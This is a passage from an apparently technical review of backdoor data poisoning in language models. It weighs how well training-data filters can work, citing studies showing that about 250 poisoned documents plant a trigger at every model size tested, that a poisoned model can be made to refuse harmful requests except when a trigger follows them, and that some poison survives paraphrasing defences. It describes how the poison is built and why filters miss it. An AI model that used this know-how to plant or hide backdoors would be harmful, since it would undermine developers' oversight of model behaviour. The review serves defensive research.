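*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on filters. Its attack builds on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, even when the text seems unrelated to that trait. The attack survived 11 data-level defences, including one that had another model paraphrase every example. The paper reports that the attack can plant behaviour that a password activates, and that even a defender who knows exactly how the poison got there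 cannot filter it out. If so, moving the filter's cut-off would not solve the problem, because even rewriting every example does not remove the signal. The paper recommends adding post-training audits and methods that examine the model's internals.

Some recent defences don't split the training set. In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) add harmless triggers with safe answers to part of the training set, then fine-tune on all of it. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) also adds triggers of its own, so that the model represents them and the attacker's trigger in the same way, and then removes that shared backdoor through training. Both report large falls in ASR, but their results don't measure how well a defender can separate poisoned text from clean text.

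### A few hundred documents in pretraining

Before fine-tuning, developers pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

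The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

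The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

If the clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens on average, the training set holds some 155 million documents. A filter that flagged 1% of them, including all the poisoned ones, would produce a suspect set of 1.55 million documents, of which about one in 6,200 was poisoned. Nobody could check that set by hand, but a developer might not need to, because discarding 1% of the text would probably do the model little harm.

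The recall needed against 250 documents is also modest. If 100 are too few to plant the backdoor, catching 60% of the 250 would be enough. But documents take little effort to write. Against an attacker who placed 10,000, the filter would need 99% recall, and the poison would still be only 0.0065% of the tokens.

The harder problem is finding a signal that ranks the poison in that top 1%. ABL and HARVEY select examples with a low loss, but no model can predict the random tokens in these documents, so their loss would stay high. Filtering out documents with high perplexity should catch them easily. That filter would be less useful against a second attack that Souly and colleagues tried, which made the model switch from English to German, because its poisoned documents contained readable German. They tested this attack by resuming training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, and its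 success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Early learning is also a doubtful sign of poisoning in language models. According to Anthropic, models trained on data containing 250 poisoned documents showed no sign of the backdoor for roughly the first half of training. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through the data, and the models needed well over a hundred of them before the trigger worked. By then they had learned a great deal of ordinary language.

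Souly and colleagues did not test a filter on any of these datasets, leaving that to future work. SEEP, ABCS, CUBE and GraCeFul all start from a pretrained model, so their results don't show whether a split would work during pretraining. Anthropic adds that the constant number of poisoned documents may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the ASR. They got similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If 250 poisoned examples are enough in a set of 100,000, an attack can succeed with 0.25% of the data poisoned, far below the 10% in GraCeFul's main tests and close to the rate at which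 CUBE failed on SST-2.

### The cost of training again

Fine-tuning is quick enough to repeat. In Wu and colleagues' timings on CoQA, ordinary fine-tuning took 252 minutes. GraCeFul took 40 minutes to filter the data and 234 to fine-tune on the rest. CUBE took 114 minutes to filter and only 120 to fine-tune, because it had discarded about half the dataset.

Pretraining takes far more computation than the image-classification runs in the ABCS tests, where an ordinary CIFAR-10 run took about an hour and a half. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 2 × 10²² operations for the 13-billion-parameter model. One graphics card sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second would need more than six years. Developers use many cards at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation, and they would have to repeat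 all of it to retrain a model that had already learned the backdoor.

The split itself could take even more computation than the retraining. ABCS passes over CIFAR-10 50 times before its final training, whereas language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. A smaller reference model would help, since one with 600 million parameters needs about 1/22 of the computation on the same text. Souly and colleagues found that models of this size learn the backdoor from the same 250 documents, but they tested that size on at most 24 billion tokens, not 260 billion. Training the small model on a sample of the text would take even less computation, but a 1/22 sample would contain only about 11 of the 250 documents, too few to teach it the trigger.

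A developer could instead keep training the poisoned model on clean text. On CIFAR-10, further training on the kept images barely weakened the backdoor. In the language-switching experiments, at least 1,700 further steps on clean text slowly lowered the ASR, by an amount that varied with how the poison had been mixed into the data. Souly and colleagues report that later fine-tuning removed their pretraining backdoors, but they do not consider this a realistic test. They cite earlier work in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning persisted through safety training, particularly in larger models.
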